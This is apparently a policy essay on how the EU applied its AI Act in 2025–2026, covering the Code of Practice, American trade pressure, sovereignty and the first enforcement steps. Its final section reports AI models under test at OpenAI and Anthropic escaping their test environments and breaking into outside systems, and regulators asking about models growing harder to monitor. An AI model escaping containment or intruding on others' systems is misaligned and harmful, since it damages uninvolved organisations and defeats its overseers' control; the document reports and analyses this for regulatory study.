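The Code is the best-supported explanation, because Virkkunen had tied her decision to it before anyone knew the outcome. According to heise online, she would consider a postponement only if the Code was not ready in time. It came out on 10 July, and most of the leading developers signed it. That removed the executives' strongest argument about models, that companies had to obey rules nobody had explained. The high-risk rules had no equivalent by November, so whether companies had the tools to comply would explain the outcome for both sets of rules.

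The Code also made a delay less valuable to the companies that might have fought for one. They had already won changes to the text. The Commission's leniency towards signatories until August 2026 was close to the grace period Google had wanted, and it required no change in the law.

A final plausible explanation is that Europe kept these rules because they fall mostly on foreign companies. Delaying the rules for high-risk systems helps thousands of European firms, whereas delaying the rules for models would mostly have helped American ones. France and Germany also had fewer model developers of their own to defend than in 2023, since Aleph Alpha had given up building large models.

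No official document gives this as a reason, and none would, since it would invite the accusation that the EU was using safety rules against foreign competitors. Some evidence also points against it. Mistral and the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs both signed the letter of July 2025, so some European developers still wanted the pause. And foreign companies are not necessarily easier to regulate, because the US government was prepared to take up the case of American ones.

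## American pressure and Europe's dependence on American security

The EU should be freer than the United States or China to restrain AI developers, because it isn't building AI to gain an edge over a military rival. But it relies on the United States for its defence, and it buys and sells key parts of the AI supply chain.

The EU has already sided with the United States on chips. When the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, presented a new trade deal with the United States on 28 July 2025, he said that the Americans had the best chip designers and that Europe had "the best machine on this planet" for printing chips, according to the European Commission's transcript. The two sides published the terms three weeks later in the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), which said the EU planned to adopt security requirements for technology "in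 line with those of the United States", to prevent leaks to "destinations of concern". The text doesn't name China, but China is the main target of American controls on advanced chips. Matching the American requirements also gives the EU access to sensitive American technology, as Nextgov's *US and EU agree to trade framework prioritizing secure chip sales* (2025) reported.

### Vance's speech in Paris

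The American vice-president, JD Vance, gave his first major policy speech in office at an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He warned that "excessive regulation" would kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said the Trump administration was troubled that some foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" (Madhani and Adamson, 2025, *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit*). He cautioned his audience against working on AI with "hostile foreign adversaries" (Stancy, 2025, *'Deregulatory flavor'*). The United States did not sign the summit's joint statement, though more than 60 countries did (AP, 2025).

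Vance wanted Europe to regulate less, but in these accounts he doesn't demand a particular change to the AI Act. Right after the speech, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, which was already stalled. A month later, the Code's drafters cut some of the paperwork in their third draft, as the companies themselves had requested.

### The letter against the Code

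The US Mission to the EU, Washington's embassy to the bloc, made a much more specific request that April. It wrote to the Commission and several European governments, arguing that the EU shouldn't adopt the Code of Practice in its current form. Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025) reported this on 25 April in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*.

The letter isn't public. The fullest account is a Bloomberg report, which The Star reprinted as *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*. According to a single anonymous source familiar with the letter, the Mission called the Code excessively burdensome and asked the EU to put the whole AI Act on hold unless it addressed the American complaints. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed only that the letter had arrived.

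The Commission answered that it would not back down, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*. A week after the letter became public, it missed its 2 May deadline for the Code. American pressure may have contributed to the delay, but publishers and several governments had also asked for major changes. According to Kroet's *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*, an AI Office official said that American companies hadn't pulled back since the change of administration and that the Code would still appear before 2 August. It came out on 10 July, and the duties for models applied on time.

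The final Code has looser rules on model theft and publishing summaries than the March draft that the Mission complained about, but stricter rules on copyright and the search for outside evaluators. If the letter had swayed the drafters, the final Code should have been clearly looser.

The request to put the whole Act on hold is harder to dismiss. The Mission made it about six weeks before Poland raised a delay at a meeting of ministers on 5 June, and wrote directly to governments, which Bloomberg didn't name. The EU later postponed the high-risk rules, so Washington got part of what it had reportedly asked for. But the technical standards were late regardless of the Mission's request, and Poland could see that for itself.

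### Tariffs and the trade statement

Donald Trump called the EU's technology rules "a form of taxation" in January 2025. By July he had threatened a 30% tariff on European goods from 1 August. On 27 July the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, met him in Scotland and accepted a 15% ceiling.

Any EU concession on AI rules would most likely appear in the joint statement of 21 August. The two sides promised to "address unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which telecoms carriers would charge large online services. Neither side mentioned the AI Act, but the EU made promises about several other laws by name, including its carbon border levy, its deforestation law and two laws on companies' sustainability duties. The two sides were therefore willing to put concessions on particular laws in writing. They could still have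 reached a private understanding on AI, and "digital trade barriers" is vague enough that the US could later use it to complain about almost any rule.

The truce on digital rules lasted four days. On 25 August Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports for "all Countries with Digital Taxes, Legislation, Rules, or Regulations" that discriminated against American companies (Washington Examiner's *Trump threatens additional tariffs on countries imposing digital taxes*). He also presented European regulation as help for China, saying such rules gave its largest technology companies "a complete pass".

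The Commission replied that regulating its own territory was the EU's "sovereign right" (Bloomberg Government, *EU Defends Digital Taxes After Trump Calls Them Unfair on US*, 2025). It also said it had told the Americans that changes to the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, were "not on the table" (Butler, *Trump threatens tariffs on nations imposing digital taxes on US tech*, 2025). That assurance didn't cover the AI Act, which the Commission proposed to amend in November. But Trump's post hadn't named the AI Act either, and the Commission had been working on simplification since the start of the year.

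### The contacts before the Omnibus

The most direct evidence of an American role in the Digital Omnibus is a Financial Times article from early November 2025, which The Irish Times reprinted as *EU set to water down landmark AI Act*. A senior EU official told the Financial Times that Brussels had been "engaging" with Washington about changes to its digital rules, including the AI Act. The article doesn't report what the Americans asked for or whether the Commission changed any clause as a result.

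*EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the Commission as saying it would "always remain fully behind the AI Act and its objectives". Regnier said the Commission had not yet decided on a delay, and neither he nor the Commission denied the contacts in these statements.

American pressure continued after the Commission proposed the Omnibus. Five days later, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, visited Brussels and offered "a cool steel and aluminum deal" if the EU rolled back its technology rules (Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick Says EU Must Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025)). The United States had a 50% tariff on European steel and aluminum at the time. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, answered the same day that the digital rulebook was "not up for negotiation" (Bloomberg Government's *EU Rejects US Demand to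 Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025)).

The threats continued in 2026. In March the American ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, said that Europe needed American AI hardware to take part in the AI economy, and couldn't expect to take part while it overregulated American companies and imposed huge fines on them (Liberal.gr's *Πρέσβης των ΗΠΑ στην ΕΕ*). On 24 July, a day after the EU fined Google €890 million, Trump announced an investigation under Section 301, an American law against unfair trade practices. He promised that the fines on American companies "will be entirely reversed" (CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*).

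That was nine days before the Commission gained its powers over providers of AI models. It took up those powers on schedule and sent its first formal requests for information in August. Trump had said the investigation would begin "immediately", but four months later the Townhall opinion column *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026) was still urging him to open it formally.

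### The fear of losing American protection

The Financial Times article reports that Brussels accepted the trade deal of August 2025 because it feared a trade war and the loss of American intelligence or weapons for Ukraine, and that officials remained "wary" of provoking the White House into retaliation. People sometimes use these security fears to explain the delay to the AI Act. That claim goes back to this article, but the article doesn't report that officials delayed the Act to keep receiving American intelligence.

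The best evidence that European governments feared for American security support comes from Sabine Weyand, the Commission's most senior trade official. She told the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung on 26 August 2025 that the trade talks had not been a negotiation. According to Brussels Signal (2025), she explained that Europe had a land war on its own continent and was "completely dependent on the United States". She said the member states wouldn't risk countermeasures because Washington might question the security partnership in return.

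Šefčovič had made much the same point a month earlier, in a more cheerful tone. Asked whether the deal was damage control, he said it was "not only about the trade" but also about security and Ukraine.

Weyand had some reason to stress security, since it excuses her own negotiators for a deal that many Europeans found humiliating. But she was also contradicting the Commission's claim that the deal was a good one, and the Commission then tried to reinterpret her remarks, according to Table.Media's *Sabine Weyand and the truth that must not be* (2025). Officials rarely make up claims that embarrass their own institution, which makes her account more believable. The fear she described may still have been exaggerated. *Dead on arrival*, a commentary from the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, argues that if von der Leyen had refused the terms, the result would probably have been some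 market turmoil, a postponement and eventually a less lopsided deal.

Together, these statements show how an arms race can put pressure on a government that has no stake in it. Washington believes it must stay ahead of China in AI, so it sees a rule that slows American developers as a gain for China. In September 2026, Puzder told an audience in Riga that the United States would not let others regulate its companies so heavily that it couldn't outpace China (Calea Europeană's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*). European governments need American weapons and intelligence because of Russia, which gives the United States leverage it can use to protect its position against China. A European official therefore has to think about Ukraine when deciding how strictly to supervise a Californian company.

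Nobody has to make the threat aloud, and it doesn't have to be likely. Šefčovič estimated that a 30% tariff would put close to 5 million European jobs at risk. If officials thought that enforcing a rule raised the chance of such a tariff by only one percentage point, the expected cost would be:

0.01 × 5,000,000 = 50,000 jobs at risk

That is a lot to set against the benefit of one safety rule, and the calculation leaves out Ukraine altogether.

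The AI Act's delays are some evidence against the theory that this pressure works. The EU kept the dates for the general-purpose model duties and tightened its supervision of products such as ChatGPT. Those duties fall mainly on American companies and the US Mission had attacked them directly, so they should have been postponed first if fear of Washington had determined the delays. American pressure also backfired at least once. According to Verfassungsblog's *Avoiding the Turnberry Trap* (2026), the European Parliament repeatedly postponed its vote on the tariff cuts the EU had promised because of American threats over Greenland and other matters, and approved parts of them only in March 2026.

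American pressure could still have affected the high-risk rules or the Commission's willingness to fine a developer. The public evidence consists of dates and statements, which can show that the Americans made their requests before the EU acted and that some officials were afraid. Proving that this fear changed the law would take something like minutes of the contacts, or successive drafts of the Omnibus that changed after a call from Washington. The Commission's denials don't settle the question either, since it would deny yielding whether or not it had.

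### Competitiveness and technological sovereignty

Europe's aims of competitiveness and technological sovereignty are easy to confuse because both respond to American dominance. Competitiveness is about how much European companies produce and earn, while technological sovereignty is Europe's ability to keep its computers, networks and AI running if a foreign supplier or government cuts it off.

Competitiveness and sovereignty can conflict. A European hospital group that buys the best American model may become more productive but also more dependent on American technology. A public buyer that chooses a weaker European model gives up performance for some protection. Simplifying the AI Act may help competitiveness but does almost nothing for sovereignty, because simpler rules also make it easier for American companies to sell in Europe.

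Von der Leyen pursued both prosperity and European AI capacity in her State of the Union speech of September 2026, described in Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). She argued that Europe could come out ahead by using AI in factories, hospitals and farming, even if others built the leading models. She also said that Europe needed AI of its own, particularly to protect national security. If she had cared only about economic output, the first argument would have made the second largely unnecessary.

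The argument for European sovereignty is about industrial policy as well as security. In June 2026 the Commission unveiled a "tech sovereignty" package that would favour European firms in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI, and was also meant to boost European manufacturing. According to the Commission, foreign companies supply more than 80% of the EU's digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. TAG24's *EU should side with Washington in "AI war" with China* describes the worries behind the package, including shortages of chips and rare earths in disputes with China and the fear that Trump could shut off American cloud services with a "kill switch". Puzder, who said "We're in an AI war with China", was concerned that Europe was trying to "decouple" from the United States. A week later Washington restricted foreign access to Anthropic's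 strongest models, which made the European fear of losing access to American technology look reasonable.

In the trade statement, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and "substantially increase" its purchases of American military equipment. Šefčovič called the access to chips a strategic achievement, because Europe needs them for its planned AI computing centres. The centres will help European companies train and run models, but relying on American chips will make the EU more dependent on the United States.

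Independence from American technology would be very expensive. After EU leaders discussed AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026, von der Leyen said that technological sovereignty would need at least €500 billion of investment in chip manufacturing, computing and advanced models (Report.az's *Costa* (2026)). The EU expects to mobilise about €30 billion, or 6% of that, for seven large computing centres. The leaders plan to return to AI in February 2027, and the Commission still has to propose how to finance the rest, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. Until that investment produces results, the United States will remain the main supplier to any European government that quarrels with it over AI rules.

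### The search for an international agreement

In 2026 the EU also pushed for an international agreement on AI safety, which Washington opposed. Europe has a clear interest in one because, if the United States and China both accepted limits, American officials would find it harder to argue that restraining US companies helps China.

In the first week of September the Americans used a meeting of the G20, the group of large economies, to promote the "Carolina Principles", which call on governments to write new rules only for genuinely new situations and not to set up special regulators for AI. All the G20 countries backed the text, according to SMARTmania's *Evropa reguluje předem, Amerika u soudu. Výsledek je podle Bruselu skoro stejný*. If so, France, Germany and Italy endorsed advice against special regulators even though the EU had already created one, the AI Office. But the text had not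 yet been published, so the commitment may be weaker than it sounds. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner in charge of technology, played down the conflict and said that America would arrive at similar limits through its courts.

Other Europeans were more ambitious. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wanted an international body for AI safety modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Von der Leyen promised to work with Canada and Britain on testing models and warning early of dangers. Later in September, Finland and Norway launched an initiative for an international AI safety body. Twenty more countries signed it, and the EU supported it. On 29 September, Virkkunen acknowledged that the United States did not want international regulation, but said that the EU would keep pressing for agreements and apply its own rules in the meantime, as mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն Թրամփին. Մենք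 կշարունակենք պնդել գլոբալ արհեստական ինտելեկտի անվտանգության կանոնների վրա* (2026) reports. Trump had dismissed concern about existential risk from AI as a hoax.

A speech in favour of a treaty is weaker evidence of European independence than the dates of the model rules. The speech places no burden on American companies, and Washington can decline to sign the treaty. Applying the AI Act to those companies imposes duties on them and risks retaliation.

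The EU tried again after the elections of November 2026, in which the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Brussels hoped a weakened Trump would make a global pact more likely. Von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss the subject with Congress but said it would take time. Virkkunen was raising it in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Several European non-profits, joined by two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to support Canada's proposal for a Technology Stability Board for AI.

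The election probably changed less than Brussels hoped. Congress can hold hearings and pass laws, but the president conducts foreign policy and can veto bills. He also keeps much of his power over trade, and the Townhall column recommended the Section 301 investigation because it wouldn't need the new majority's consent. Trump remains in office until January 2029, and the EU has planned for the period after him. Its legislation on the trade deal lets the arrangement lapse on 31 December 2029 unless the EU renews it (Newswav's *‘We have other countermeasures ready’ if US disrespects EU trade deal*).

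## The first enforcement, after AI agents broke into outside systems

In July 2026, days before the Commission's powers over model developers took effect, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests meant to keep them away from real systems, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

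Before it had sent its first formal request, the AI Office therefore had a real case of loss of control and cyber offence, two of the four risks that signatories of the Code must always assess. The case was legally difficult because the Act exempts research and testing done before a model's release.

### What the companies told Brussels

On 31 July a Commission official said both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, The Indian Express reported. This is modest evidence that the Act was already influencing them. The duty to report serious incidents had applied for a year, but the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone for ignoring it. It would be stronger evidence if either company had reported an incident it never meant to make public, since a company about to announce bad news loses little by telling its regulator first.

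The public saw none of these contacts. A day before the officials spoke, Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the European Digital SME Alliance had complained that Europe's response to the first autonomous intrusion on record "has been silence". The Alliance had wanted rules for models in 2023.

By November the Commission sounded less well informed. Henna Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents but that the AI Office still had no overall picture. The office had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her account doesn't necessarily contradict the one from July, because the officials were talking about the first disclosures and she was talking about several months of incidents,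 some at other companies.

Virkkunen's explanation was that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. This weakens any duty to report. The Code's deadlines run from when a company learns that its model was involved, so no deadline starts if an agent breaks into a server and nobody at the company notices.

The AI Office also runs a tool for whistleblowers at AI companies and a complaints channel for businesses that build on other companies' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Employees are probably the better source, since they are more likely to know about an escape that their company has missed or played down.

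### The requests for information

The AI Office may use its formal powers where informal dialogue is not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It first used them within four weeks of gaining them. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, which can't be right for all of them because Borak had reported them three days earlier. Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, so Mondaq's date is probably that of her announcement. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September.

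By early December it had asked three sets of questions:

| Sent | Recipients | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Late August 2026 | Some developers of the most advanced models | Security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release |
| Late August 2026 | More than 30 companies that had published no training summary and had not joined the informal dialogues | Copyright and training data |
| Autumn 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Break-ins by their models |

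Most of what is known about the first set of requests comes from an interview Virkkunen gave to the news outlet Euractiv, which Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) summarises. The Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft, whether by people or by other AI systems. It also asked what access they give outside evaluators and whether they act on the evaluators' recommendations. Some developers received no request because the AI Office had already been in close dialogue with them.

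Sparing companies that cooperate is reasonable, but it has a drawback. The Commission can fine a company for giving misleading answers to a formal request, but not for misleading it in an informal meeting.

According to these accounts, the August questions also didn't cover how models under test had reached other companies' systems. The questions would have made sense even if the July incidents had never happened, and the AI Office may well have drafted them earlier.

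Virkkunen first named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients on 9 October, in an interview reported in dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She said several Chinese companies had also received binding requests. No Chinese developer has signed the Code, so this is the first known formal step under the Act against Chinese developers. The requests also weaken Trump's complaint that European technology rules spare Chinese companies.

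Bloomberg reports that the questions about the break-ins went out in October, but Virkkunen said in Lisbon on Monday 9 November that the AI Office had sent them the previous Friday. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* says the Commission had the replies on 24 November and had sent each company two requests, which fits a general request followed by a specific one. If Virkkunen's date is right, the Commission sent its formal questions about the incidents 99 days after Anthropic's disclosure.

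The companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed in their risk assessment and security as a result. According to Uuk's summary of a Rapporteur report, the Commission also asked about signs that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

It is unclear why only these two companies got such questions. Punto Informatico reported that Virkkunen also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models when she addressed the Scientific Panel on 9 October. OpenAI and Anthropic may have disclosed earlier and in more detail. If so, other developers could conclude that disclosing incidents invites investigation. Concealment is still riskier, because failing to report a serious incident is itself a breach with the same maximum fine.

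### The Scientific Panel

In June, the Commission appointed 60 outside experts to the Scientific Panel, which advises the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Commission called the panel to a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring advanced models, and models that help to build their own successors, according to its page on the panel.

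After that meeting, the panel contributed questions to the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. It met again on 23 November, this time in Brussels as well as online, and discussed its first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel can also formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, but its known contribution to this case is the questions.

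Kai Zenner, an adviser to the MEP Axel Voss, had criticised the rules for choosing the panel. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, written in a personal capacity, Zenner (2025) objected that the member states had insisted on at least one expert per country and on 80% of the seats for the EU and four neighbouring countries. He doubted that every small country had a specialist in the most advanced models, and he wanted people who had tested such models from outside the companies that build them.

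The governments got their quotas, with at least one expert from each of the 27 member states on the published list and only ten of the 60 from outside the EU and the four neighbours. But Zenner also got much of what he wanted, because the list includes Yoshua Bengio and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing firm Apollo Research.

Experts like Hobbhahn may have conflicts of interest, because developers hire firms like his to test their models. The Commission has to check such contracts before it appoints anyone to evaluate a model, so it may be unable to appoint the people who know most about testing frontier models.

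### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

Article 2(8), as quoted by Apollo Research, exempts "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before they reach the market. Punto Informatico reports that some lawyers conclude a model still under test is entirely outside the Act. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page seems to agree, since it places research, development and prototyping before release outside the regulation. In mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated whether the Act covers models still under test as the central question in the case.

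Article 55, by contrast, requires providers to assess and reduce the systemic risks that come from developing a model, as well as from selling and using it. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the Commission considers that a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training, and that the duties apply from then on. Signatories of the Code also promise to continue developing a model only if they find its risks acceptable.

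A complete exemption for testing would make part of Article 55 pointless. The article requires adversarial tests, and a recital asks for them particularly before a model's first release. If everything before release were exempt, the AI Office could never object to how a company ran those tests. A more sensible reading is that the exemption keeps the Commission out of individual experiments, but a company that sells the most capable models in the EU still has to show that it manages the risks of developing them.

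The Commission has taken a different line, at least in public. An official quoted by Punto Informatico said that it would not apply the rules during the testing phase, but that the Act applies if a model gets out and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

That reading has two weaknesses. First, the Act applies to models that a company places on the market, which means supplying them commercially, and a model that breaks out has not been supplied to anyone. The official is in effect replacing a test based on sale with one based on consequences. Second, Hugging Face is American, so any effect on the EU market would have to come through its European users or other victims. Punto Informatico lists European websites among the targets of the incidents, and in November the Commission was still asking which incidents had affected the EU.

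The second weakness is that the reading limits the rules more than it needs to. If they apply only once a model has escaped, a developer with careless containment breaks no rules as long as no model gets out. Assessing risks during development is meant to prevent escapes, but on the official's account the AI Office could not object until one had happened.

The Commission could also argue that a test that ends up on other people's servers is testing in real-world conditions, which the last sentence of Article 2(8) leaves outside the exemption. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and that definition doesn't fit an accident well.

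### Which models got out

One of the OpenAI models involved was Sol, the company's flagship, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If Sol was already on sale in the EU in July, the lawyers' objection fails, because the exemption ends when a model is released.

Unfortunately for the Commission, OpenAI's technical report attributed the "broadest confirmed role" to a different model, which the company used only internally, as Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. She argues that companies can't assume a model is out of scope just because it stays in-house. The Commission's guidance covers internal models that affect the rights of people in the Union, so it could apply if the break-in exposed Europeans' data, but nobody has shown publicly that it did.

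*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), written for Apollo Research seven months before the incidents, sets out four ways the Act could cover models and systems that a company never sells. One is that the Act covers systems whose output is used in the EU, so it might apply to an American developer whose European staff use the output of an internal system.

He also sets out the objections. OpenAI would probably cite a separate exemption in Article 2(6) for models built solely for scientific research, and it did call its model a research model. However, a company that uses research to improve commercial products would have trouble showing that science was the sole purpose.

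The timing of the incidents is another difficulty. The duties for models had applied since August 2025, but the article on fines took effect only on 2 August 2026, after both disclosures. A fine for what happened in July would invite an appeal for that reason alone. The Commission could more safely fine the companies for what they did or failed to do afterwards, such as leaving their risk assessments unchanged. The companies' answers to its question about what they had changed would provide evidence for such a case.

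Enforcement over accidents during tests could also discourage testing, which is a reasonable concern but not enough to justify leaving tests alone. Developers have to push a model hard, with few safeguards, to find out what it can do. If every mishap leads to proceedings, they may test less or describe their tests more vaguely. But the Act requires the tests, so a company that cut back on them would also be taking a legal risk, and the organisations that were hacked had not agreed to take part in any test.

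### The proceedings planned for the winter

On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, although the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

A request for information comes before an investigation and involves no finding that anyone broke the law. Several outlets were therefore wrong, in the legal sense, when they wrote in October that the EU was already investigating the two companies. As of 5 December the Commission had opened no proceedings over the incidents and had fined no developer under the Act's rules for models.

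Bloomberg's sources offered a different legal theory from the official's, saying that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This case is stronger because it rests on Article 55's wording about development, so the Commission wouldn't have to argue that an escaped model has been placed on the market. It also concerns how the companies prepared their tests, and they should have plenty of documents about that.

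Proceedings could end without a fine if the companies offered binding commitments. Christoph compares this to competition cases, which often end with a change in behaviour and no finding of guilt. An obvious commitment would be to run dangerous tests only on machines with no internet connection. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, suggested at a summit in Dublin on 14 October that new models should probably start in offline test environments, according to The Straits Times' *AI worms, ‘major’ incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*. Christoph warns that if the first such talks produce only vague assurances, developers will conclude that the AI Office wants to avoid conflict.

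### A team of about 38

The AI Office has 145 staff in six teams, a Commission official told Soares. Of these, 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Stan puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people, and Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement. The counts probably differ slightly because their dates and definitions differ.

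The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. Measured against the safety team alone, the office has:

38 ÷ 160 ≈ 24%

That comparison is a little harsh, because lawyers in the compliance team work on these models too. Counting both teams gives 72 people, or 45%. But if the safety team alone had to grow to 160, it would need about 30 more people a year for four years, while competing for recruits with the companies it supervises, which pay several times as much.

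Pour Demain campaigns for strict enforcement, so its figure is not a neutral estimate. But the Code's drafters had asked for 100 people in the safety unit. They estimated that at most 15 companies would fall under the strictest rules. At that number, the present team has two or three people per company to read every Model Report, follow up on incidents and judge whether the company's tests were good enough.

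The 38 extra posts the Commission wants for its Digital Omnibus tasks depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The team that examines the models may not grow much.

By early August, Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, had been appointed lead scientific adviser, a post that was still empty in the spring. But deciding whether OpenAI contained its models properly takes security engineers who can read its logs, and working on July's break-ins leaves them less time for the next model.

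Touzet concluded that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Its action in August was broader, since most of its letters were about training summaries. These letters took little work to send, and the missing summaries were a clear breach that could be identified without technical judgement, but the office still has to read the replies.

### The pace compared with the Digital Services Act

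The Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, is the closest precedent for enforcement on this scale. Its duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first formal proceedings, against X, that December. Proceedings against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed. None of them led to a fine in the first year, according to Christoph. The Commission issued the first fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025.

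If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic this December, it will have acted about four months after gaining its powers, as it did with X. If it waits until January, the gap will be five or six months. Neither would be slow by the standards of European regulation. If the cases then take as long as X's did, the first fine will come at the end of 2028, by which time both companies will have replaced the models concerned many times.

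The AI Office has had some advantages over its predecessor, the platform team. It spent a year in informal talks with developers before its powers began, and it oversees far fewer companies in the strictest tier. But the platform team had more staff and years of experience from competition cases, as Christoph notes. Its early cases also concerned things any user could see, such as deceptive design on X. When a laboratory fails to contain a model, there is little trace outside the company unless the model breaks into someone else's system.

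Christoph had suggested in May that the office start by sending requests to every signatory, to establish a baseline before anything went wrong. The office acted within weeks but sent requests only to selected recipients, and it asked its most probing questions only after the incidents.

### Critics on both sides

Before the enforcement powers took effect, SaferAI and other organisations wrote to Ursula von der Leyen and Virkkunen asking them to use the powers "with confidence and resolve". Touzet thought the first three to six months would set the tone for years. That period ends in early February 2027, so proceedings in December or January would fall within it. She also warned against focusing on cyber risks just because they had caused a visible accident and biological risks had not.

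In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked EU leaders for the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Their strongest point, as Uuk summarizes it, is that the heaviest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify such claims, for example about computing use and test results. The break-ins partly support this point if Virkkunen is right that companies don't always know what their agents have done, because then even an honest declaration can be wrong.

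Industry's criticism was milder than in 2025. At the Dublin summit, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, asked for a "balance" between safety and the speed of innovation. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, instead called for new safety laws, including mandatory incident reporting. The AI Act already requires such reporting from providers of the most capable models, so in Europe his proposal would mainly extend the requirement to others.

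The stronger resistance is legal. A company that accepts the Act in general can still argue that its laboratories are exempt, and OpenAI and Anthropic have strong reason to do so if proceedings open. Bloomberg expects proceedings to add to tensions with Washington.

Virkkunen blamed competition. In Dublin she said that companies were not investing enough time and resources in testing. She told dpa that some were under pressure to release products they had not tested enough, and that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. Competition may well shorten tests, but it doesn't explain the July incidents well. The models got out while the companies were testing them, so the containment around the tests failed. More testing without better containment would give models more chances to escape.
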